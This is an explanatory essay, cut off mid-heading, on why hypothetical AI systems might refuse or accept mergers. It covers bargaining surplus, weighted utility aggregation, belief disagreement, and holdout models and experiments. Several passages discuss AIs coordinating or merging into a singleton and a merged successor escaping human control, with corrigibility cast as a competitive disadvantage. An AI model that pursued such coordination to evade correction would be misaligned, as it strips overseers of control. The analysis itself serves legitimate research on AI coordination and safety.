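# Why AI systems might refuse to merge: holdout, private information and bargaining power

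## Why refusing an efficient merger needs explaining

In a hypothetical merger of AI systems, several systems would hand their resources to one successor, which would pursue an agreed combination of their goals. The idea developed on mailing lists and forums about advanced AI, and it now appears in forecasts of how competition between powerful systems might end. By merging, systems with different goals would no longer need to fight, arm against or police one another. Some writers therefore expect powerful AI systems to merge voluntarily, perhaps until only one remains.

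If the prediction that everyone gains from merging is right, a party that refuses is either making a mistake or has a reason that the prediction leaves out. Economists face the same puzzle with strikes and lawsuits, and political scientists face it with wars, because the parties could often have settled beforehand and avoided the losses.

### What counts as a merger

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for a pair of corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but add agency costs, which are what owners lose because managers and staff have their own goals. Dai thought the comparison would favour merging for AIs. Two AIs could create a third that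 tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it), then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI would have only the agreed goals, so agency costs would not recur. The original AIs would have to check it only once, while building it, which Dai judged much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If the analysis holds, he wrote, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent without rivals.

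A contributor to a later discussion broke the procedure into steps. The AIs bargain over the design of the joint system, build it at a site they both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. The contributor wanted the transfer arranged so that any deviation by one AI would help the other. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of these could all adopt one combined utility function if someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify the change and enforce the agreement. He suspected that this process would stall once only two groups remained, because they would have no third party.

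Trade differs from a merger in that both parties survive with their own goals and assets, and every later exchange needs a new bargain and some assurance of delivery. The members of an alliance pool their efforts for a purpose, but they also keep their own goals and can leave. Engineers use "merging" to mean averaging the parameters of two neural networks, usually descended from the same base model, in the hope of getting one network with the skills of both. Those networks own nothing and have no say in whether they are merged, so no bargaining takes place. A merger in Dai's sense could still involve ordinary training. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives, as one example of a bargaining topic, the model spec of a jointly trained successor, which is the document that sets out how the successor should behave.

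Other arrangements between AIs are easy to confuse with mergers. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, a Chinese AI and a stolen American one enter something "akin to a 'corporate merger'" by combining hundreds of thousands of instances of both into one entity. These two and a third AI later divide outer space 50-25-25 and design another AI to enforce the division. Neither arrangement is a merger as Dai defined it, because the parties keep separate goals and claim separate shares. The second is closer to a treaty with a very reliable enforcer.

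### Surplus, disagreement payoff and efficiency

*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast published in 2025, has an ending in which Agent-5, the leading American system, and its weaker rival from the Chinese company DeepCent build a successor whose goals mix theirs. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubted that the two systems would do this. He illustrated the alternative with a direct conflict that has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control.

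Suppose each system values full control at 100, defeat or destruction at 0, and x% of the resources at x. The first row of the table then follows from Gatlen's odds. The treaty row is an invented addition, in which the two sides split the resources 80-20 and each spends 5 guarding its border.

| Outcome | Agent-5 | DeepCent's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Armed treaty | 75 | 15 | 90 |
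| Joint successor, 80-20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Joint successor, 65-35 | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets without an agreement, here 40 for one system and 10 for the other. The surplus is the parties' total gain from agreeing, here 100 − 50 = 50. An outcome is efficient if no available alternative is better for everyone. When the parties can transfer payoffs between them, as in this example, the efficient outcomes are those with the largest total. The treaty gives both systems more than conflict does, but it is inefficient as long as a merger is available, because both do better with the 80-20 successor.

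Every division of the full 100 is efficient, so efficiency does little to determine who gets what. Agent-5 gains from any share above 40 and its rival from any share above 10, so both prefer any deal that gives Agent-5 between 40 and 90 to conflict. An 80-20 split preserves the ratio of their chances in a fight, while 65-35 gives each its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. The choice of merger weights (the numbers that fix how much each party's goals count in the merged system) is therefore a dispute of its own. Within the range, whatever one side gains the other loses. Most of the trouble with mergers arises because both sides want a deal but have opposed interests over its terms.

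With more than two parties, the same ideas need the vocabulary of coalition theory. A coalition is any nonempty group of players, including a single player, and the grand coalition contains all of them. Where payoffs are transferable, each coalition S has a worth, v(S), the total its members can secure together. In the example, v is 40 for Agent-5 alone, 10 for DeepCent's AI alone and 100 for the pair, which is also the grand coalition. A game is superadditive when any two coalitions with no members in common can secure at least as much together as apart, so that v(S ∪ T) is at least v(S) + v(T). Mergers seem to fit that condition well, because a merged system could always run its parts as they ran before, and so should do no worse apart from the cost of building it. The fit is looser for rivals who may attack each other, because this definition of worth assumes that outsiders' actions don't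 change a coalition's total.

### The case for merging

The case rests first on the claim that conflict is wasteful. The best-known statement of this claim is from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed*, quoted in the forum entry *Values handshakes*. An AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks complete defeat and diverts resources from its goal to arms. The winner may be left weak enough for a third party to attack, and the loser may do something drastic before it is defeated, even destroy the universe. Peaceful traders also waste resources, on Dai's transaction costs.

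If conflict destroys value, some division of the undamaged whole leaves everyone better off than fighting would, as the table shows. This requires something divisible. Control over a successor's goals looks divisible enough, and where it is not, the AIs can use a lottery instead. Gatlen described a contract that deletes Agent-5 with a probability of 20% and DeepCent's AI with a probability of 80%. Each AI then has the same expected payoff as under the 80-20 successor, and neither risks mutual destruction.

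The case also needs agents that can find such a division and enforce it. Alexander supposed that superintelligences could predict who would win a fight, which would make fighting unnecessary. If both know and agree that the odds are 60-40, each can replace itself with a previously agreed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in that proportion. Alexander preferred this to a treaty that gives each half the universe, because the successor can put every resource to its best use without trading and presents a united front to outsiders. A treaty followed by good trade would recover much of the first advantage, so the argument for merging over trading rests mainly on Dai's point about costs, plus the united front. The merger needs almost no further enforcement, because once the successor holds everything, neither original has the means to go back on the deal.

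Debraj Ray's *Binding Agreements II* (2006), a set of lecture notes on coalitions, attributes to Ronald Coase the view that people who can write binding agreements would always negotiate an efficient outcome. Bargaining power would affect only how they divide the surplus. With transferable payoffs, the parties pick whatever maximises the total, and if only one outcome does so, they reach it regardless of who is stronger. If we apply this argument to AI systems and assume superadditivity, meaning that groups can achieve at least as much together as they can separately, then all the systems merge into a grand coalition, with stronger systems getting a larger say in the merged goals. On this view, bargaining power gives a system a reason to ask for better terms but not to refuse the merger.

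Ray later questioned the conclusion. In his model, a player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth, and whoever first rejects the proposal makes the next one, after a delay that reduces everyone's payoff. The proposer must therefore offer the responders enough that they don't reject the proposal and make their own. Because it keeps only part of the surplus, it prefers the coalition that leaves it the most, which may not be the one that is best for all the players combined. In the variant where one player makes all the offers and the others can only accept or reject them, that player captures the whole surplus and the outcome is always efficient. Free negotiation among equals can be inefficient even when everyone has complete information and agreements are binding.

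### Bargaining or enforcement

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post that treats merging as one way AIs could coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who care whether the locals obey the law. On this view, humans are safe if the robots keep peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves. He also argued that a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way, so this safety measure could put its owner at a competitive disadvantage.

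Under the post, one commenter objected that people often fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on how to divide the gains, and that AIs would have the same difficulty. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger part of the problem. Large companies suffer from shirking, empire building and red tape, which get worse with size because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone agrees to stop. Academics chase publications because a rule that rewards papers is easier to enforce than one that rewards work on the most important problems. The commenter's own examples were two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. The commenter then partly withdrew the objection, reasoning that war happens only if the sides lack common knowledge of who would win (a claim close to one of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war), and that AIs may be better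 at establishing it.

Dai answered that even common knowledge is not enough without enforcement. Suppose country A has a 0.9 chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion, and both know it. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll it can attack anyway, which raises its chance of conquering B from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B would do better to fight at once. Paying B to surrender also fails without enforcement, because A could take back the compensation after the takeover.

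The example shows that bargains collapse when nobody can enforce them, but not that enforcement is enough for them to succeed. Dai claimed only that easier enforcement would probably reduce coordination costs greatly. He admitted that he had not thought much about how AIs might bargain better, and suggested that access to their own utility functions might let them use formal bargaining rules. If he is right about enforcement, the commenter's worry grows, because the parties to a merger would have only the weights in the successor's goals left to fight over, and those weights are worth fighting over because they are permanent. Another proponent of merging had conceded in an earlier discussion that the aim was "to eliminate courts, not bargaining".

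### Doubts that AIs will coordinate unusually well

Other readers also doubted the enforcement half. An AI's values may be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can write down, and one sceptic likened AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Software that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break a promise and disappear more easily than a person can. Dai replied that AIs need not write their values down, because they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode them and optimise for a weighted average of the outputs. Gatlen doubted that anyone could extract values that are fused with the rest of a system, and he asked how a weaker AI could verify that a much stronger partner was building the successor honestly. The weaker side would demand better terms to cover that risk, perhaps better than the stronger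 side would accept. Dai's single check at construction is easy only if the parties are roughly equals or the design is simple.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, accepted that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but argued that this ability is a matter of degree and will grow step by step. Humans would then see AI agency concentrate gradually and could respond, and they would probably hand over control when AIs coordinated only modestly better than people do. A critic answered that gradual growth does not stop advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent. Both can be right, because Barnett's argument is about when mergers become possible and who is in charge by then. It does not explain why AIs that can merge would refuse to.

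The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could still have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, because some incompatibilities between strategies have little to do with bargaining skill. Two negotiators may prefer different deals that both would accept, each insist on their own for understandable reasons, and end up with neither.

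The main objections to the merger prediction challenge different steps in the argument. Goals may be so difficult to combine that a successor can't represent an agreed division at all. A party whose consent is required can gain by holding out on a deal that benefits everyone. A party that can free ride may do better by staying outside than by joining, and with three or more parties, two may do better as a pair than in the grand coalition. If the parties' relative strength shifts, terms acceptable today may become unacceptable, so reliable enforcement of a merger that nobody can undo is a reason for caution. Alexander's two AIs start with shared knowledge of the odds, which parties with private information may lack. According to impossibility theorems, no bargaining procedure can always reach the efficient deal when parties can hide what they know. Reliable enforcement can also lead to commitment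 races, because an agent that can bind itself to a merger can also bind itself to a demand.

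## Agreeing on the merged system's goals

An AI that merges hands over everything it has and gets in return a say in what the successor pursues. Most writers on mergers express that say with one formula:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of the two AIs, w₁ and w₂ are the merger weights, and U is the utility function of the successor. The successor takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of U over the possible outcomes. In some cases the formula gives one of the AIs a good reason to refuse to merge, even though it looks like a neutral way to compromise.

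### Why a weighted sum

John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about how a society should combine its members' preferences. Writers on mergers apply it by treating the successor as the society and the merging systems as its members. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a precise version, which has two conditions. First, society and each of its members rank lotteries over outcomes as expected-utility maximisers would. Second, society prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member prefers the first and no member prefers the second. If both conditions hold, society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant that affects no choice. The weights are positive, and they are unique if each member has a preference between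 some two lotteries that all the other members rank equally.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* where the addition comes from. To apply their argument to a merger, suppose that the successor can carry out a paperclip project, a staple project, both or neither, and that each original AI cares only about its own project. In one gamble, a coin flip decides whether both projects go ahead or neither does. In another, it decides which one goes ahead. Each AI has a 50% chance of getting its project in either gamble, so each is indifferent between them, and the successor must be indifferent too. If doing neither has a value of zero, half the value of doing both equals half the value of the first project plus half the value of the second, so the value of doing both is the sum of the two projects' values.

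The theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark get equal weights by adding an impartiality condition. That condition suits a moral observer, but a strong AI negotiating with a weak one has no reason to accept it.

The weights also differ from shares of the resources. In the earlier example, Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI each valued x% of the resources at x. A successor with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gains 0.8 from every point spent on Agent-5's goals and 0.2 from every point spent on the rival's, so it spends everything on Agent-5's. With equal weights it is indifferent between all divisions, so no pair of weights makes it prefer 80-20. Weights lead to a particular split between the two sides only when returns diminish. If each system valued a share s at the square root of s, weights of two thirds and one third would produce an 80-20 split, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce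 roughly 94-6. The two sides therefore can't tell how a pair of weights would divide the resources until they know the shape of each other's utility functions.

### The scale of each function

Multiplying an agent's utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the agent's choices. The unit of utility is therefore arbitrary, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can choose scales that already have the weights built in. So "equal weights" means nothing until the parties agree on the scales.

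The invented figures below show how much depends on this. Three plans are open to the successor, and the weights are equal throughout.

| Successor's plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Sum | Sum with the staple AI's scale tripled | Sum with the staple AI's scale stretched to include a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
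| All staples | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The successor chooses the mixed plan on the original utility scales. If the staple AI triples all its utility numbers, which leaves its preferences unchanged, the successor makes only staples.

One remedy is to rescale every function so that the party's worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, but someone has to decide which outcomes count. Suppose the staple AI dreads a disaster that nobody is proposing and scores it at −3 on its original scale. If the disaster counts as its worst outcome, the scores of the three proposed plans become 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Because these scores are closer together, the staple AI's preferences among the plans carry less weight, and the successor makes only paperclips. Karni and Weymark call their own use of the 0-to-1 scale a normative judgement, and an AI that loses by such a judgement can dispute it.

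Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose a bargaining rule that ignores such remote outcomes. It includes only the alternatives that leave every party at least as well off as disagreement would. The rule rescales each party's payoffs so that disagreement is 0 and its best result among those alternatives is 1, and the parties choose the alternative with the highest total. In the Agent-5 example, where the disagreement payoffs are 40 and 10, Agent-5 can get at most 90 and its rival at most 60. If Agent-5 gets x, the total is (x − 40)/50 + (90 − x)/50, which equals 1 whatever x is. Every division in the range therefore ties, including the ones that give either side the whole surplus, so the rule doesn't select a division when the two goals trade off one for one.

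### Paperclips, staples and a coin

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), a message to the SL4 list, describes a case in which Dai's earlier merger proposal fails because of the weighted sum. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe.

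A successor that maximises the sum of the two functions gets 1 for reaching either target. It therefore pursues whichever target it is more likely to reach, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose its chance of success would be 95% with paperclips and 94% with staples, while a war would give the paperclip AI a 40% chance of reaching its target and the staple AI a 20% chance. (The percentages are illustrative.)

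| Arrangement | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Successor with equal weights | 0.95 | 0 |
| Coin flip, then a successor with one goal | 0.475 | 0.47 |

If both AIs know the odds, the staple AI prefers war to the merger. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a slightly higher weight on staples makes the successor abandon paperclips, and then the paperclip AI refuses. At the one ratio that balances the two goals, the successor is indifferent, and neither AI can count on the outcome. They could agree more easily if neither knew beforehand which target would prove easier, because each could then regard the merger as roughly an even bet. So better forecasting, which Alexander expected to make peace possible, can also remove a reason to merge.

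The difficulty comes from expected utility theory. A maximiser values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, so it can't rank a 50-50 gamble between two outcomes above both of them. The two AIs together need that ranking. Peitler and Schlag prove a more general result about two standard bargaining rules, including the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. When two parties divide one unit of utility, the Nash solution gives each a half. A coin flip for the whole unit gives the same expected payoffs, so an arbitrator who follows the rule must rank the coin flip above either party's outright win, which no expected-utility maximiser can do.

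Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an irrational one, and that decision theory may need a wider notion of rationality for agents that represent groups. A simpler solution is to hold the lottery before building the successor. In a later forum discussion, one participant proposed that the AIs bargain over a probability distribution on the weights, draw from it once, and give the successor the weights drawn. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses the same device for a jointly owned machine, which may randomise between policies once, at the start, and must then keep to its choice. The successor is then an ordinary maximiser, and only the founders, as a pair, preferred the lottery to either of its outcomes.

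The coin must be flipped before any successor has the summed goal, because a successor with that goal would have no reason to flip it and would just make paperclips. The AI that loses the flip must also be unable to withdraw, or the lottery fails for the same reason as the die roll between Dai's two countries.

A lottery makes agreement possible, but the AIs still have to bargain over its probabilities. With the odds above, both AIs would prefer any lottery that gives paperclips a chance between about 42% and 79% to war. The paperclip AI will want 79% and the staple AI will want 42%.

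### When the AIs believe different things

Dai's other example in the same message involves no conflict of goals. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and a notice says each attempt will cost $1 the next day. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different prior beliefs.

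If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than 2. Suppose they merge into an AI whose beliefs are the average of theirs. If neither gives the other's guess any real chance, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged AI leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

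At most one of the guesses can be right, so at least one AI is refusing because of a mistake. But each AI expects to lose from the merger, given its own beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. According to results by the economist Philippe Mongin, cited by Peitler and Schlag, a group whose members disagree on the probabilities cannot both respect their unanimous preferences and behave like a single expected-utility maximiser with its own beliefs. Averaging in some other way would not solve the problem in general.

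Critch worked out what an efficient joint system has to do instead. In his model, two parties build a machine that acts over a series of steps and learns from what it observes. They have different goals and different beliefs about the world, and each knows what the other believes. He proved that the machine's policy is efficient if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it chooses at every step the action that maximises

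w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

P₁ is the probability the first party's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first party would expect from the action after seeing the same observations. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for the second party. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to pursue that party's goals, and it shifts weight towards the party that better predicted the observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

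Critch illustrates this with a cake that a robot must allocate. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an even split gives them 20 each. Under the formula, equal starting weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour if the cake looks red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. A robot with fixed weights can't allocate the cake by colour in this way, and it always leaves at least one of them worse off.

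In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet, and the robot settles it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which presents the same theorem for agents that serve several principals, describes the shifting weights as a kind of bet-settling. On this view, Dai's safe is no longer an obstacle to merging. If the successor judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, and reserves the safe's contents for that AI's goals, it values each attempt at 2.7. It therefore tries both combinations, as the separate AIs would have done.

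In exchange, each party accepts that its goals will lose influence whenever its predictions turn out worse than its partner's, even on questions that have nothing to do with those goals. Suppose each AI had given the other's combination a 1% chance. When one combination opens the safe, the weight of the AI that favored it rises ninetyfold relative to the other's, and the new ratio applies to everything the successor does from then on. Small differences in prediction also add up. If one party gives a probability of 60% to each thing that happens and the other gives 50%, weights that started equal reach a ratio of about 38 to 1 after twenty observations.

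Each party must also let the successor act on beliefs that the party itself considers false when the partner's goals are at stake. Critch and Russell say such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. In a full merger, the side that loses the bets has already handed over its resources and can't back out, which protects the deal but makes it more dangerous to sign.

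An AI that maximises expected utility and trusts its own beliefs should accept all this, because it expects to win most of the bets. It has a better reason to refuse if the other party demands fixed weights or averaged beliefs. However, the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves only the first party's goals is also efficient, and his formula takes no account of what each party could get without a deal. The theorem also assumes that the two have already heard each other's views and still disagree. If Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, she should revise her beliefs or offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information, rather than bet against him. Critch adds that parties may misstate their beliefs or their alternatives to get better terms.

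Dai was less troubled by the theorem. He expected AIs that can merge to adopt decision procedures that keep their form under merging, much as theorists already look for procedures that an agent using them would not want to change. He suspected updateless decision theory might be one. Roughly, an agent that follows it acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. He said he had not spent much time on the question.

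### AIs without explicit utility functions

All the models above give each AI a utility function, but today's systems are neural networks that nobody has programmed with one. A sceptic in one discussion therefore thought that saying AIs could merge their utility functions was not much better than saying humans could merge theirs.

The theorems don't require an agent to store a utility function, because any agent whose choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility behaves as if it had one. The objection is stronger if AIs fail to satisfy the axioms, since there are then no functions to add and the weights have no definite meaning. AIs that do satisfy them still have to find out each other's functions. Dai admitted that even under his proposal to average the outputs of two networks, the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights for the average.

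He gave two replies to the sceptic. The first was that a self-improving AI will probably end up with an explicit, stable representation of its values, because that protects it from drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. The second was that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together, and he expected the process to be much easier for AIs and use far fewer resources. He thought AIs with simple values, such as a paperclip maximiser, would have an advantage on both counts.

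The reply about successors is stronger because it doesn't depend on what self-improvement will do to an AI's values. It shows that AIs can merge without utility functions, but a merger without them loses much of what made it look easy to agree on. Instead of negotiating over two numbers, the parties would have to agree on a design or a training process and predict what values it will produce. Each could refuse because it doubts the prediction, even if it likes the terms.

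Some commitments may be impossible to average. Dai's example is an AI built to accept human correction. If humans can shut down or alter the successor, the partner's goals survive only as long as those humans allow it. If they can't, the correctable AI has given up the human control its design was meant to preserve. A lottery between the two kinds of successor would be fair to both AIs, but the correctable one could not agree to it without accepting some chance that the successor escapes human control. If it works as intended, it will refuse unless its overseers approve, whatever weight the partner offers.

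## Holding out and free riding

An AI might refuse to join a merger that would benefit everyone because it is holding out or free riding. A holdout refuses or delays because the deal needs its consent, so the others may offer it better terms. A free rider refuses because it expects the others to merge anyway, and it hopes to benefit while keeping its own resources and goals. The refuser is holding out if the deal would collapse even with everyone else signed on, and free riding if the deal would go ahead and leave it better off than joining would.

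The usual example of holdout is land. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) describes a buyer who would pay $250,000 for two adjoining plots but nothing for either alone, while each owner values its plot at $100,000. The sale would create a surplus of $50,000, but either owner can block it, so each can demand most of the surplus. The economics blog Marginal Revolution illustrates free riding in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) with a dike, which protects everyone nearby, including neighbours who paid nothing towards it.

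The obvious remedies for holdout and free riding work against each other. A unanimity rule prevents free riding, because no deal exists until everyone joins, but it gives every party a veto. Letting the others proceed without a party removes its veto but may make staying out attractive.

### Why the last signature costs the most

Suppose three equally strong AIs can each secure 20 alone, any two can secure 40 by merging, and all three together can secure 100. Suppose also that two of them merge first and then bargain with the third, with the pair and the third AI each taking half the gain. Without this second deal, the pair has 40 and the third AI has 20, so the deal adds 40. The third AI ends up with 40 and the pair with 60, or 30 for each member. The last AI to join gets a third more than each of the others because the whole gain depends on its agreement. All three would therefore prefer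 to join last, and if they all wait, nobody merges.

This happens only if the contributions are complementary, meaning that most of the value appears when the last AI joins. If two AIs could already secure 70 by merging, the third would add only 10. It would get 25, and the two early members would get 37.5 each.

Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, model this with a buyer who needs objects from several sellers and pays each one as soon as they agree. The full set of objects is worth 1, and any smaller set is worth nothing. The two sides take turns making offers, and each period of delay multiplies everyone's payoff by the discount factor δ. When only one seller remains, the buyer can't recover what it has paid the others, so it bargains with that seller over the full value of 1. The seller gets δ/(1 + δ) if the buyer makes the first offer and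 1/(1 + δ) if the seller does. Both shares are about half when δ is near 1.

Any seller who expects the others to accept can therefore refuse, become the last one and collect about half of the project's value. To close with all the sellers at once, the buyer has to offer each of them at least δ/(1 + δ) of that value, or about 0.49 if δ is 0.95. With two sellers, the buyer would keep about 0.03, and with three it would have to pay about 1.46, which is more than the project is worth.

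Whether the deal still goes through depends on who can see the offers. Suppose the buyer can get a small payoff by walking away and every seller sees every offer. Then there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in which the buyer offers every seller a price of zero. All but one accept, and the remaining seller gets about half the value one period later. The others accept because a second refusal would make the buyer walk away, leaving the refuser with nothing.

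If each seller sees only its own offer, the buyer's threat to walk away is no longer credible, because the buyer may have secretly settled with the other sellers and would then have good reason to keep bargaining. Each seller can again expect to be the last to settle, and when the parties are patient, the buyer gives up in the first period.

The result for open offers shows only that an efficient outcome is possible. Other equilibria exist, and with two sellers the buyer walks away at once in one of them. The sellers who accept a price of zero do so only because refusing would also bring them nothing. A buyer that gains nothing by leaving can't threaten to leave, and its share falls towards zero as the parties become more patient.

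A merger may be more transparent than a land purchase, because each party can read everyone's merger weights in the successor's design before signing. But an organiser could still secretly compensate some parties in another way, such as by giving them computing power beforehand.

An organiser who can proceed without the last party has a much stronger bargaining position. In the model, a buyer who holds every object but one can expect about half of the total value from bargaining with the last seller. The buyer can therefore credibly threaten to go ahead with an incomplete project only if that project is worth more than half of the total value. If it is, there is an equilibrium in which every seller signs at once and the buyer keeps the whole surplus, whether offers are open or secret. Miceli and Segerson (2011) looked for the minimum conditions for holdout under complete information. They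 too stress the inefficiency of partial assembly, along with the role of commitment.

### When more bargaining power hurts the parties who have it

Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022) show in *Collective Hold-Up* that a group of invited parties can be worse off when each of them has more bargaining power, even though an AI invited to merge would presumably want as much as it can get.

In their model, an organiser needs the support of q out of n agents, with q < n, and meets them one at a time in random order. At each meeting the organiser makes the offer with probability φ, and otherwise the agent does, so φ measures the organiser's bargaining power. An agent who agrees settles the payment immediately and leaves the negotiation. Once q agents have agreed, the project goes ahead, and the organiser gets v, each supporter gets z and each remaining agent gets w.

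If v is large and φ is small, the agent whose support completes the set can take most of v. The organiser foresees this and won't pay much for early support. The agents foresee it too, so they wait, hoping to sign late. The negotiation slows until the delay removes the advantage of waiting.

In an invented example, the organiser needs three agents out of five, with v = 100, z = w = 10 and δ = 0.95. If the agents make all the offers, the formula in *Collective Hold-Up* gives each meeting a 2.6% chance of producing the first signature. After that, each meeting has a 2.1% chance of producing the second, and the third follows at once. The project takes more than 80 meetings on average, and each agent's expected payoff at the start is about 2.7. If the organiser makes all the offers, the first three agents it meets sign immediately, and each agent's expected payoff is about 8.1.

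The delay can occur whether the project helps, harms or does not affect the remaining agents. It does depend on payoffs losing value over time. For a given v, the delay disappears as δ approaches 1, provided that the organiser makes at least some of the offers and supporters do no worse than outsiders. The organiser then loses little by waiting for an agent who asks for less, and the agents compete with one another. AI systems that exchange offers in milliseconds would be close to this limit.

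If outsiders do better than supporters, the organiser's gain, v, must also be enough to compensate all q supporters for the difference, which takes at least q × (w − z). Under a unanimity rule, the organiser can't replace anyone, so the agents no longer gain by giving up their bargaining power.

### Holdout in the laboratory

Economists have tested holdout with people playing for money. Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a game in which several people had to agree to an exchange, varying the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holding out was common, and on average it raised the earnings of the people who responded to offers. Both sides bargained more aggressively at the start when they had several rounds, but nearly all the exchanges eventually happened.

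In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) found larger losses and concluded that holdout can reliably produce big inefficiencies. In their experiment, a buyer had twelve minutes to buy one unit from each of four sellers and could profit only by buying all four. Everyone could send messages, but only the seller who received an offer could see it.

Winn and McCarter reviewed the land-assembly experiments and found that multi-round negotiations failed between 0% and 41.4% of the time, averaging 8.7%. They caution that in most of these experiments the sellers could earn money only by getting high prices, because the designers gave them a cost of selling and no value for keeping their land.

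In their own experiment, a buyer faced two sellers, each player knew only their own valuation, and every round of delay reduced everyone's payoff. The participants lost 18.1% of the available surplus. Much of the delay came from buyers, who made final offers below the profit-maximising level in 60% of cases, while sellers turned down profitable offers in 22.6%. Some apparent holdout is therefore due to buyers offering too little.

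Sellers held out much less when the buyer could replace them. When Winn and McCarter let the buyer purchase a less valuable substitute plot, the loss fell to 11.5% and sellers refused only 6.7% of profitable offers. They also describe a 2011 experiment by Cadigan and others in which the buyer needed only two of three landowners and each extra round cost 10% of earnings. All 64 groups reached a deal, after 1.85 rounds on average. Compulsory purchase did not help, because although sellers refused few profitable offers, participants lost 18.6% of the surplus by spending money to influence the price and by making some sales that destroyed value.

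The advantage of signing last is less clear in experiments than in theory. When two sellers bargained in turn with a buyer, and each was paid whether or not the other sold, the first seller sometimes earned more than the second, and most sellers preferred to go first. People may underrate the last position or fear that the deal will fail before their turn. The theory assumes that the parties think through every later stage of the bargaining, which advanced AIs might do more reliably than people.

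### Gaining from a merger without joining it

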